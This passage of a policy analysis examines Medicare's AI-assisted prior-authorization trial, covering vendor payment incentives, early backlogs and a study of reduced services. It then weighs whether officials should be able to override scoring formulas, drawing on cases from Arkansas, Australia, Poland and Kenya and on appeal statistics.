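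Doctors whose requests are usually approved can be exempted from the process. The first exemptions were due in July 2026. To qualify, a doctor must submit at least ten requests in an assessment period of up to a year, and the vendor must approve at least 90% of them. The vendor can lower that threshold but can't raise it. An exemption lasts at least a year, and the vendor may ask for up to ten sets of records a year to check that the doctor still deserves it.

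This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it depends on the vendor's own decisions. A vendor that wrongly refuses a fifth of an honest doctor's requests keeps that doctor in the trial and can go on earning money from the refusals.

### What a vendor earns by refusing

CMS pays vendors nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, it calculates the payment as

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

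- The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state, over the previous 12 months, for a visit that included the service. CMS adjusts it to current local prices and leaves out the patient's share.
- The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare was already saving that money.
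- The quality multiplier is 100% for a vendor that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for one that earns less.

Suppose the benchmark for a procedure is $4,000, contractors denied 10% of such claims in 2025, and the vendor has a middling quality score:

- After the discount: $4,000 × 0.90 = $3,600
- The vendor's 25% share: $3,600 × 0.25 = $900
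- After the quality adjustment: $900 × 0.95 = $855

If the doctor had already performed the procedure, CMS would start from the actual bill instead of the average.

The vendor normally earns the $855 only by refusing the doctor's first request. If it approves a resubmission within 120 days, it gets nothing. It also gets nothing if the doctor or patient wins an appeal before CMS settles the accounts, and CMS takes the money back if an appeal succeeds later. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling, although it may advance half of the expected total.

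The vendor earns the same $855 whether the doctor agrees that the procedure was unnecessary or gives up on the paperwork. CMS also deducts nothing if Medicare pays for a different treatment instead.

### The actuary's warning and the safeguards

CMS's actuary, whose office estimates programme costs, warned that vendors would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", as quoted in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a newsletter article by a critic of the trial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the actuary's estimates, among other records, by suing CMS.

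CMS replies that a vendor has good reason to decide correctly the first time, because it receives only one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of every resubmission. That incentive may be weak. Suppose, for illustration, that each review costs the vendor $40 and a request meets the coverage rules. If the vendor approves the request, it loses $40. If it wrongly refuses, it loses $80 in total when the doctor resubmits and wins, but gains $855 when the doctor gives up. On these numbers, the vendor does better by wrongly refusing such requests than by approving them, unless doctors get about 96% of the refusals reversed.

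The limit of one payment may not be absolute either. Under the participant guide, a request made at least 120 days after the first decision counts as new for payment purposes, so the vendor could apparently be paid more than once for a patient who needs repeated treatment.

Quality scores are a modest deterrent. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for EFF that a low score cuts payments by only 5–10%. In the example above, a vendor with the best score would earn $900,000 from 1,000 refusals. With the worst score, it would earn $810,000 and could make up the difference with about 112 more refusals.

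CMS can withhold all payment from a vendor or remove it from the trial, which is a more serious threat if the agency is willing to act on it. The vendor's clinicians may also have no personal stake in refusals, but their employer sets their workload and decides what they see, as private insurers do with their own reviewers.

### The first three months

Most of what is known about the trial's early months comes from CMS's records. EFF released about 1,000 pages in September 2026 and over 800 more in October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) presents the October pages as evidence of further problems. Hanson reports that between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six vendors about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of refusals.

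| State | Vendor | Problems that CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days (6 February) |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline of 5 February (20 February) |
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to providers or patients (27 February) |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" (17 March) |
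| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No such letter in the released records |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No such letter in the released records |

The vendors mostly blamed the rushed start, though Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. That may be true, but technical problems can still delay care if they keep a decision from reaching the patient.

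Refusals were also common. According to EFF, two vendors alone refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Medicare Advantage insurers approve around 95% of requests, but comparing Virtix with them is unfair because CMS chose services that it thought doctors overused. Vendors can also refuse requests because of technical errors, which are likely to be common while doctors are learning a new system. HEALTH CARE un-covered says the records reveal "thousands of inappropriate denials", but counts of refusals don't show how many broke the coverage rules.

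There is better evidence of delay. January figures show that two vendors missed the three-day target for many requests and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. Hanson reports that they were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone, whereas before the trial they had usually completed these procedures within about two weeks. Hospitals dislike prior authorization, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who published the survey, wants to end the trial, but the hospitals' account is consistent with CMS's own letters.

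Ohio's experience suggests that patients can face long delays even when a vendor isn't trying to refuse requests. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it had not fully tested its software, which would lack some functions. The company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Yet in a March survey, one Ohio provider described waiting over a month and a half for the tracking number that Medicare assigns to each request. Others described patients crying in pain. Providers with complaints were probably more likely to answer, and the records don't show how long Innovaccer approved every request.

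CMS responded fairly quickly with a form of institutional oversight. It set deadlines, demanded explanations and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. In the summer it also ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the required turnaround times, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. But Green's proposal would have required evidence that the software and its reviewers worked together before they handled real cases, and CMS went ahead knowing that at least one vendor had not finished testing.

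Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state, could not walk because of severe back pain. After three weeks, Virtix refused the injection his doctor had prescribed, and it took another four weeks to get the procedure approved, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports. The eventual approval suggests that the first refusal was wrong or that his doctor's first request was incomplete. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, had for several years driven two and a half hours each quarter for a similar injection. This year he made one wasted trip because he lacked approval, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

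### Fewer procedures

The first statistical study of the trial appeared in *JAMA* on 26 October. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University examined how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted services. Their data came from more than 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics.

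The study used difference-in-differences. It measured how monthly visits in the six trial states changed between 2024–2025 and the first six months of 2026, then subtracted the change in all other states and the District of Columbia. For example, if visits fell by 18% in the trial states and by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the trial would be a fall of about 15%. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the trial.

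Visits for steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% (109.6 fewer a month), and visits for the other targeted services fell by 19.5% (56.3 fewer a month). These published figures imply an overall fall of about 16%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a fall of about 20% for the targeted services, but that matches only the services other than injections.

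The trial probably caused most of this. TechTarget also reports that Neprash and Barnett found no significant change in services that did not need approval, so it is unlikely that doctors in the trial states were just less busy. Any national change in how Medicare pays for skin substitutes should have affected both groups of states.

The size of the lasting effect is less certain. Some of the missing visits may have been delayed rather than cancelled, since a patient still waiting for approval in June would count as a missing visit even if she had the injection in August. CMS had announced the trial in June 2025, so some patients may have hurried to have procedures before it began, which would have raised the earlier numbers and made the fall look larger. The trial also covers only six states, and one of the vendors there had planned to approve everything at first.

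The study provides little information about how much money Medicare saved, because injections account for two-thirds of the missing visits while skin substitutes account for most of the spending. A small change in the use of skin substitutes could affect Medicare's budget more than thousands of missing injections.

### Was the missing care needed?

Neprash said the key question they could not yet answer was "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". If 90 of every 100 missing injections would have done no good, the trial would have spared 90 patients a pointless procedure and left ten in avoidable pain. The fall in visits would be the same if those proportions were reversed.

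CMS could learn much more by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refused requests, as HHS OIG did for Medicare Advantage. Healthcare Dive reports that CMS says it audits vendors' decisions, and that members of Congress have asked when it will release the audits. But a sample of refusals would leave out patients whose doctors never requested approval, perhaps because they expected a refusal or lacked staff to handle the paperwork. To learn what happened to those patients, researchers would have to compare later pain, mobility and use of other treatments between the trial states and other states.

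The trial also can't isolate the effect of AI, because CMS changed several things at once. It introduced prior authorization, gave the work to new companies, encouraged them to use AI and paid them by results. Any of these could have reduced the number of procedures. Prior authorization might have done so even if clinicians had read every file without software, since some doctors would have stopped requesting approval.

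Separating the effects would take further comparisons:

| Question | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| What does prior authorization do? | No approval required, against approval by clinicians without AI |
| What does AI add? | Clinicians without AI, against clinicians with AI, at the same company and on the same pay |
| What does the payment formula do? | The same AI and clinicians on a fixed fee, against a share of savings |

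The *JAMA* study compares having no approval requirement with having all of the changes together, so it cannot isolate the software's effect. CMS could measure that effect within the existing trial by having vendors send a random share of requests to clinicians who cannot see the software's output. If independent experts then judged both groups of requests, CMS would also learn whether the software led clinicians to refuse care that met the rules.

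EFF asked for any tests of the vendors' systems for accuracy, bias and hallucinations. Its index of the main records released so far includes contracts, status reports and vendors' applications, but no such tests. The published figures also don't show how often clinicians overrode a proposed refusal, so nobody outside CMS and the vendors can tell whether the required clinicians are catching errors or mostly confirming what the software suggests.

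### Congress and expansion

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the vendors. It also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. Democrats in Congress introduced resolutions to repeal WISeR, but in July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking one up.

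Some Republicans have been more sympathetic than that vote implies. On 9 June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment to bar CMS from spending federal money on WISeR or similar programmes, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The spending bill containing it stalled, and Congress passed a temporary law that left the trial running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try again in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

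CMS has said that it may add more companies, regions and services in later years. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the possible additions. The document predates the launch, and CMS has not announced that it will adopt these additions. But some would require urgent decisions, which CMS kept out of the first year. A 23-day backlog like New Jersey's could harm someone waiting for cancer treatment far more than someone waiting for a routine injection.

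## Should officials be able to override a formula?

A clinician at a WISeR vendor can at least decline to confirm a refusal that the software proposes. In some public programmes that use a fixed scoring formula, the official who assesses a disabled or elderly person must accept the care hours or budget that the formula produces, even if she thinks the result is plainly wrong. Governments defend this as equal treatment, because people who give the same answers get the same help whoever assesses them. Critics reply that these people may have very different needs.

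### Who has the discretion

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of officials' discretion, their freedom to choose between lawful decisions. Lipsky, an American political scientist, wrote about public employees who deal with citizens directly, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. He argued that their choices add up to the policy citizens actually experience. A law may entitle disabled people to the home care they need, but a visiting nurse decides whether that means two hours a day or six.

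Lipsky thought public services could not do without officials' judgment, because nobody can write rules for every situation. But he also described how officials with too many clients and too little time fall back on routines and stereotypes, and may favour people who are easy to help.

Suppose a formula based on a questionnaire gives 100 people 20 hours of care a week each. Ninety of them need 20 hours, and ten need 30 for reasons the questionnaire doesn't cover. If nobody can override the formula, those ten people are 100 hours short in total. Now suppose nurses can override it, and they give six of the ten the extra hours they need, but also give five extra hours each to eight persistent people who don't need them. The shortage falls to 40 hours, while the programme pays for 100 extra hours, 40 of them unnecessary. People with equal needs also now get different amounts, depending partly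 on how hard they push.

Taking the power away from the nurse leaves discretion with whoever chose the questions and the weights. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that computers had moved discretion from front-line officials to system analysts and software designers, and that in some agencies the front-line official had vanished. They thought computers had made the application of the law almost perfect, but asked who controls the designers' choices and how an agency can be fair in difficult cases. A designer who undervalues incontinence never meets the clients and shortchanges everyone in the programme, not just the clients of one nurse.

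A later review of the research, *Digital discretion*, suggests that computerised discretion can strengthen democratic and ethical values but weaken professional and relational ones. This is plausible for care budgets, since a formula prevents a client's manners from affecting her budget but often fails to account for circumstances such as her only carer being about to move away.

### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgment

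Arkansas's Medicaid program pays attendants to help disabled people at home with tasks such as eating, washing and dressing. Until 2016, state nurses assessed each person and used their judgment to set the weekly hours of help. The Arkansas Department of Human Services then adopted a scoring system called Resource Utilization Groups. Nurses still interviewed each person, but software used the answers to place the person in a group, which determined the hours.

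Colin Lecher investigated the system for The Verge in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). The formula used about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments. In a handful of categories, a score of three instead of four could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. The formula cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

Several people sued. In 2016 a federal judge, D.P. Marshall, considered the cuts affecting Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease. In a separate case in the state courts, Ledgerwood and others alleged that the new system had reduced their hours by an average of 43%, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). That average covers only the people who sued.

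Lecher describes several errors that the litigation exposed. A software vendor had used a version of the formula that did not properly account for diabetes. Another coding mistake mishandled cerebral palsy and produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. One assessor had recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was missing.

An override would have helped with some of these errors more than others. A nurse could have seen at once that the amputee's score made no sense. She could also have noticed that a client with cerebral palsy was getting too few hours, but she could not have found the coding mistake, because she saw only the result. Still, if nurses across the state had kept overriding results for people with cerebral palsy, the department would have had a reason to check the code long before a court case forced it to.

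In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new rule. The plaintiffs argued that the department had not properly told the public that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment, and the court agreed that they were likely to win. The trial judge struck the rule down in 2018. Neither ruling established a right to an override, so a state that gave proper notice might lawfully adopt an equally rigid formula.

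### Australia's locked assessment

Australia's formula is rigid by law. The government's Support at Home programme pays for services that help older people stay out of nursing homes. It has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low can lose between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

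An assessor interviews the older person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the person's priority on the waiting list. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, describe three layers in the funding calculation:

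1. what the person can and cannot do
2. how well her existing help meets her needs
3. "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help

HelloCare (2025) reported that the department calls this a rule-based process and not AI. That is mostly right, since the same answers always give the same level. But the third layer consists of regression equations, which use weights fitted statistically to data, and the published rules did not include them. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called it a black box because the public had no meaningful explanation of how answers became results. Both descriptions can be right, because the department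 could read equations that were unavailable to older people.

HelloCare reported that guidance from May 2025 still let assessors adjust the tool's results. But a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove that power, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Since 1 November 2025, assessors who recommend ongoing home support must accept the level the tool produces. They can override the tool only to recommend something else, such as end-of-life care, a short recovery programme or a nursing home. The department's prepared answers made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, though assessors could use culturally appropriate questionnaires within the tool. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organisations that employ assessors, as part of managing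 their contracts.

Ministers argue that this leaves room for professional judgment. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). He has a point, because an assessor needs skill to decide whether a woman can shower safely, and the assessor's answer affects the level assigned. But the assessor can apply that skill only to the questions included in the assessment.

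### What the 22,000 assessments showed

The department's own papers suggest that the more than 22,000 assessments it cites in defence of the formula are weaker evidence than they seem. Assessors collected the data in a trial that began in April 2023, and the department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough. Taylor Fry reviewed them mainly for use in a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It advised running such systems for a period without affecting funding, and said it had not examined whether this one was good enough to replace a human decision-maker.

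Some measures also had less data than the total suggests. Assessors seldom used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the conditions for taking them. Those scales therefore provided little data on people with these problems from which to build a formula.

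The designers treated experts' estimates of how much support each person needed as the right answers, according to the critique in the Hindustan Times, which found no public evidence that anyone had tested the results against outcomes. More data would not fix this weakness, because a formula that reproduces expert estimates perfectly is only as good as the experts, and the Swiss disability studies showed that experts can disagree widely about one person. Ideally, the designers would have recorded what care people received and whether they did well on it.

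### Complaints and official reviews

In September 2025, two months before the lock took effect, the Commonwealth Ombudsman urged agencies in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) to be willing to check automated decisions. Complaints about the IAT soon followed. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had over 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients receive more funding, so these examples need checking.

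Formal reviews are somewhat better evidence. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department changed or set aside 132 (59%) of the 224 decisions it finished reviewing and confirmed the other 92. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 failed because the applicant had no legal standing to ask. People who complete a review are likely to have the strongest cases, so 59% is a poor estimate of the error rate among all assessments. A changed decision could also result from an assessor's recording error rather than a fault in the formula.

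On 26 October 2026 the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the system. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he found that many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate and that the department had acted unreasonably in introducing it. He thought officials had set up legal rules without understanding how important parts of them worked, and perhaps still did not understand them. One complaint came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

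Anderson did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) points out, and he called for an independent clinical evaluation. His report is therefore strong evidence of bad administration but weak evidence of how many people received the wrong level. He also found faults that an override alone would not fix. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, and its accounts gave the impression that earlier trials and consultations concerned the current model.

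### A one-way override

By early July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to restore the override, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. Rae promised his own solution, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). That month the government announced that assessors could refer questionable results to the department, but Anderson doubted this would be enough. The government also plans to begin reviews in exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), and expects to publish an independent review of the assessments in the first half of that year. In November a Senate committee again called for immediate changes to the law, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

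The Senate's bill would let assessors overturn a result only if the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. That protects the people whom a mistake would hurt most. But a formula that places some people too low probably places others too high, and those people rarely complain, so spending would only go up. Head Topics reports that more than 390,000 people were receiving ongoing packages in June. Raising one in ten of them by one level, at an average of A$10,000 each, would cost A$390 million a year, or just under 1% of the aged care budget. That is affordable, but the cost would double if assessors raised one in five.

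A waiting list is ordered, so when an assessor moves one person up, everyone that person passes waits longer. Those people are not present when the assessor decides. Overrides of priority therefore need a common standard more than overrides of funding do.

*IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the government now lets assessors reopen a completed assessment and amend the answers, which sector experts call a workaround. This is useful if an assessor ticked the wrong box. But if she recorded everything correctly and the tool gives level 3 when she is sure the woman needs level 5, she can get that result only by overstating the woman's disability. An auditor can read the reason for an open override and disagree with it, but can't easily tell a false answer from an honest correction. If the department later uses such false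 answers to update the formula, it will be relying on bad data.

### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Opponents of the IAT often compare it with Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only totals for longer periods. In many cases the software spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

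Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Her income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so the software would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits and calculate a debt she did not owe.

Before Robodebt, staff usually checked such a mismatch with the employer or the recipient. The scheme removed most of that checking and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

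The staff had been useful because they obtained the missing fact, not because they had better judgment than a computer. An official who could cancel any debt but saw only the average could not have known which ones to cancel. The calculation was also wrong for anybody with uneven earnings, and that includes a large share of people who move on and off benefits. Keeping the staff would have prevented much of the harm, but the government should never have treated an average as proof.

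Outside scrutiny did not stop the scheme early either. The Ombudsman investigated it in 2017, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

A law that grants discretion can also fail if nobody changes the software. In 2022 Parliament gave officials the legal power that assessors of the elderly now lack, by requiring agencies to consider individual circumstances before they cancelled a job seeker's payment. The agencies did not update their systems, which kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*.

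### Polish clerks who could change the result

Clerks in Poland's job centres could change the profile that software assigned to an unemployed person, but they rarely did. From 2014, a clerk asked each unemployed person 24 questions, and the software used the answers to assign one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from work, could get very little.

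In Poland, clerks changed the profile that software assigned to an unemployed person in 0.58% of cases, according to official figures in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The low rate could mean that the software was nearly always right, or that clerks left most of its errors uncorrected. If just 5% of profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most 12% of the errors, even if every change they made was an improvement.

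Likely reasons why clerks rarely changed the computer's decision include lack of time, fear of having to justify a change to a supervisor, and a belief that the computer was objective. None of these would appear in the law that gave clerks the power to make changes. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out in a statute what personal data it would use for profiling, and the government ended the system the following year.

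The Polish and Australian cases complicate the arguments both for and against letting officials override a formula. Polish job centre clerks had the legal power to do so but seldom used it, while Australian assessors lack that power and want it. The assessors are clinicians who have seen the patient at home and have a professional view of what she needs. A clerk who has just read out 24 questions may know little about the person beyond the answers. Experiments have also given mixed results on whether officials can tell good advice from bad.

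### Kenya's predicted incomes

Kenya uses a formula to decide what people pay for health insurance, and the problem there is mostly the method. Under a reform that President William Ruto began in 2023, informal workers must contribute 2.75% of their income. They make up over 80% of the workforce, and few have payslips or tax records. The Social Health Authority (SHA) therefore asks about details such as their roof, their toilet and whether they own a radio, and predicts their income from the answers, a method economists call proxy means testing. The government also uses this method to identify the poorest households, whose contributions it pays, according to KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024).

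The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the model with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. The model is a linear regression, a simple form of machine learning, with 43 variables and separate weights for rural and urban households. The SHA trained it on a 2021 survey of 17,000 households to predict each household's consumption per person, a proxy for income. The journalists trained their own version on 80% of the survey households and tested it on the other 20%. The SHA gave them the formula and the list of variables but not the weights, so its model may differ somewhat from theirs.

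Their version of the model overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and estimated it correctly for only 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the richest. It placed about four in ten of the poorest 40% of households above that group. One elderly farmer in Murang'a County sometimes skips meals, but has a covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational training. Under the model, he and his wife would pay more than 2.5 times what they should.

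These errors follow from the mathematics. The rural model explains 46% of the variation in consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale. In a linear regression, this means that the prediction for a household far from the average moves, on average, only 46% of the way towards its true position. Suppose average rural consumption is KSh 8,000 a month per person (an invented figure):

- A household at half the average consumes KSh 4,000. The model predicts about 8,000 × 0.5^0.46 = KSh 5,800, so the household pays about 45% too much.
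- A household at twice the average consumes KSh 16,000. The model predicts about 8,000 × 2^0.46 = KSh 11,000, so the household pays about 31% too little.

Better variables would reduce the problem, but any imperfect model of this type overcharges the poor on average. Shortly before the 2024 launch, IDinsight, a consultancy the SHA had hired, warned the government that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, writing for Africa Uncensored, say consultants considered the model essentially unfixable. IDinsight proposed a more complicated version, but when Lighthouse Reports tested it, the share of correct classifications fell from 54% to 47%.

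The SHA defends proxy means testing as an internationally recognised method. It says 92% of informal households have assessed contributions of KSh 850 a month or less, according to Citizen Digital's *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*. That figure shows that most bills are low in shillings, but not that they are proportionate to income. The lowest listed band starts at KSh 300, which is 2.75% of a monthly income of about KSh 10,900. A household that earns less than that and gets no subsidy pays more than 2.75%, even if the model predicts its income perfectly.

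A household cannot easily object to its bill, because it cannot recalculate it without the weights. The SHA did not disclose even the formula until Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to answer the journalists' request. How the SHA handles individual objections is poorly documented. Being able to correct wrong entries would not help the farmer, because his answers were accurate.

A local official who could override the prediction might help someone she can see is skipping meals. But if the model overcharges most of the poorest households, she would have to reassess nearly all of them without payslips. Her power would also bring back the risk of favouritism and bribery that Mathauer and Oranje hope automation will reduce. Overrides might help some desperate families, but the government would do better to change how it charges poor people, for example by exempting more of them outright and recovering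 the money through taxes. Lighthouse Reports did not compare the test with any alternative, so it remains unclear which would work best.

### When to change the decision and when to change the formula

An override helps most when the official knows something relevant that the formula leaves out, and when such cases are rare enough to handle one at a time. An Australian assessor who learns that a woman's only carer is about to enter hospital is in this position, as was an Arkansas nurse assessing an amputee recorded as having "no foot problems". The official must also be able to use the power without risking her job or her employer's contract.

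If assessors keep overriding a formula for the same reason, the formula is probably flawed. Suppose they override 60 results in 1,000. If they give 50 different reasons, the cases reflect the ordinary variety in people's lives, and overrides are the right way to handle them. If 40 of the 60 concern people with dementia who live alone, the designers should add a question or change a weight. Otherwise everyone in that group depends on getting an assessor who is willing to object. Until the formula is fixed, overrides protect at least some of them.

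Open overrides are valuable even to a government that cares mainly about consistency, because they record where experienced clinicians think the formula is wrong. Australia lost that record when it stopped assessors from overriding funding levels. It now has to rely more on complaints and review requests, which come from people who know how to make them.

Discretion makes decisions less consistent, but an agency can measure the inconsistency. It could publish how often each assessment organisation raises or lowers the formula's results, and have several assessors judge the same sample of cases without seeing each other's answers. If one organisation raises the results of 2% of its clients and another does so for 20% of similar clients, somebody should find out why. If an agency finds that its officials are no better than chance at spotting errors, it would have a good argument for locking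 the formula. Australia locked its formula without publishing any such comparison.

Some disputes about a formula's accuracy are really about money. If a government can afford only 80% of the care people need, it can lower the formula's weights until the totals fit the budget, and every assessment will appear to show that people need less. Assessors who override the formula to restore the missing hours for their own clients would be spending from a budget they did not set and cannot see. The government should set the formula to measure need, publish the result, and announce the 20% cut separately so that voters can judge it.

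## Can appeals replace review before the decision?

Since Australia stopped its assessors from overriding the formula, older people with the wrong funding level have had to ask for a review. A health insurer could work the same way, with software refusing requests on its own and a person reviewing them only when a patient or doctor appeals.

Relying on appeals is attractive because clinicians would spend their time on disputed decisions. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Spending 15 minutes on every refusal would take clinicians about a million hours. If they reviewed only the appeals, they could spend more than two hours on each in the same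 total time.

The reviewer also learns from an appeal what to look for, such as the MRI patient's weak foot. In the sample of refusals from 2019 that HHS OIG re-examined, insurers reversed every wrongful refusal of prior authorization that anyone appealed.

But most of the wrongful refusals stood. HHS OIG estimated that the 15 insurers wrongly refused 1,631 requests in one week and had reversed only 343 of them (21%) when it asked for the files three months later. Appeals therefore caught at most about a fifth of the errors, since insurers found a few of the 343 themselves. Even the dermatology physicians did better, catching about a third of their AI tool's errors, although their task was very different. People appeal more often now than in 2019, so appeals may catch more errors. But insurers' staff had already had a chance to correct these cases, and software that refused requests on its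 own would probably leave more errors for patients to find.

### How often people appeal and win

The table shows the latest figures for Medicare Advantage and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy individual insurance. It also includes traditional Medicare. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Refusals | Appealed | Appeals overturned | Overturned, as a share of all refusals |
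|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicare Advantage prior authorization** | | | |
| All services, 2024 (4.1 million) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term acute care, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| **Traditional Medicare prior authorization**, fiscal year 2022 (72,029) | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| **Marketplace in-network claims**, 2024 (about 85 million) | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

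The overall Medicare Advantage figures have been fairly stable. In 2023, people appealed 11.7% of refusals, and insurers overturned 81.7% of the appealed refusals, wholly or in part, according to the American Hospital Association's *KFF* (2025), a summary of an earlier KFF analysis. In 2019, people appealed 7.5%. The post-acute care figures come from an HHS OIG study of 19 insurers covering about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care.

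The marketplace figures are harder to interpret. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers only states that use the federal website HealthCare.gov. It reports that insurers upheld the denial in 66% of appeals, but its published counts (165,863 of 262,982) give 63%. CMS withholds counts below ten, which may explain the gap. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (Lo, Long and colleagues, 2025) originally reported that people appealed about 1% of denied claims and that insurers upheld the denial in 56% of those appeals. According to a notice added to that analysis, CMS later corrected the underlying data, so the change between the two years may not be real.

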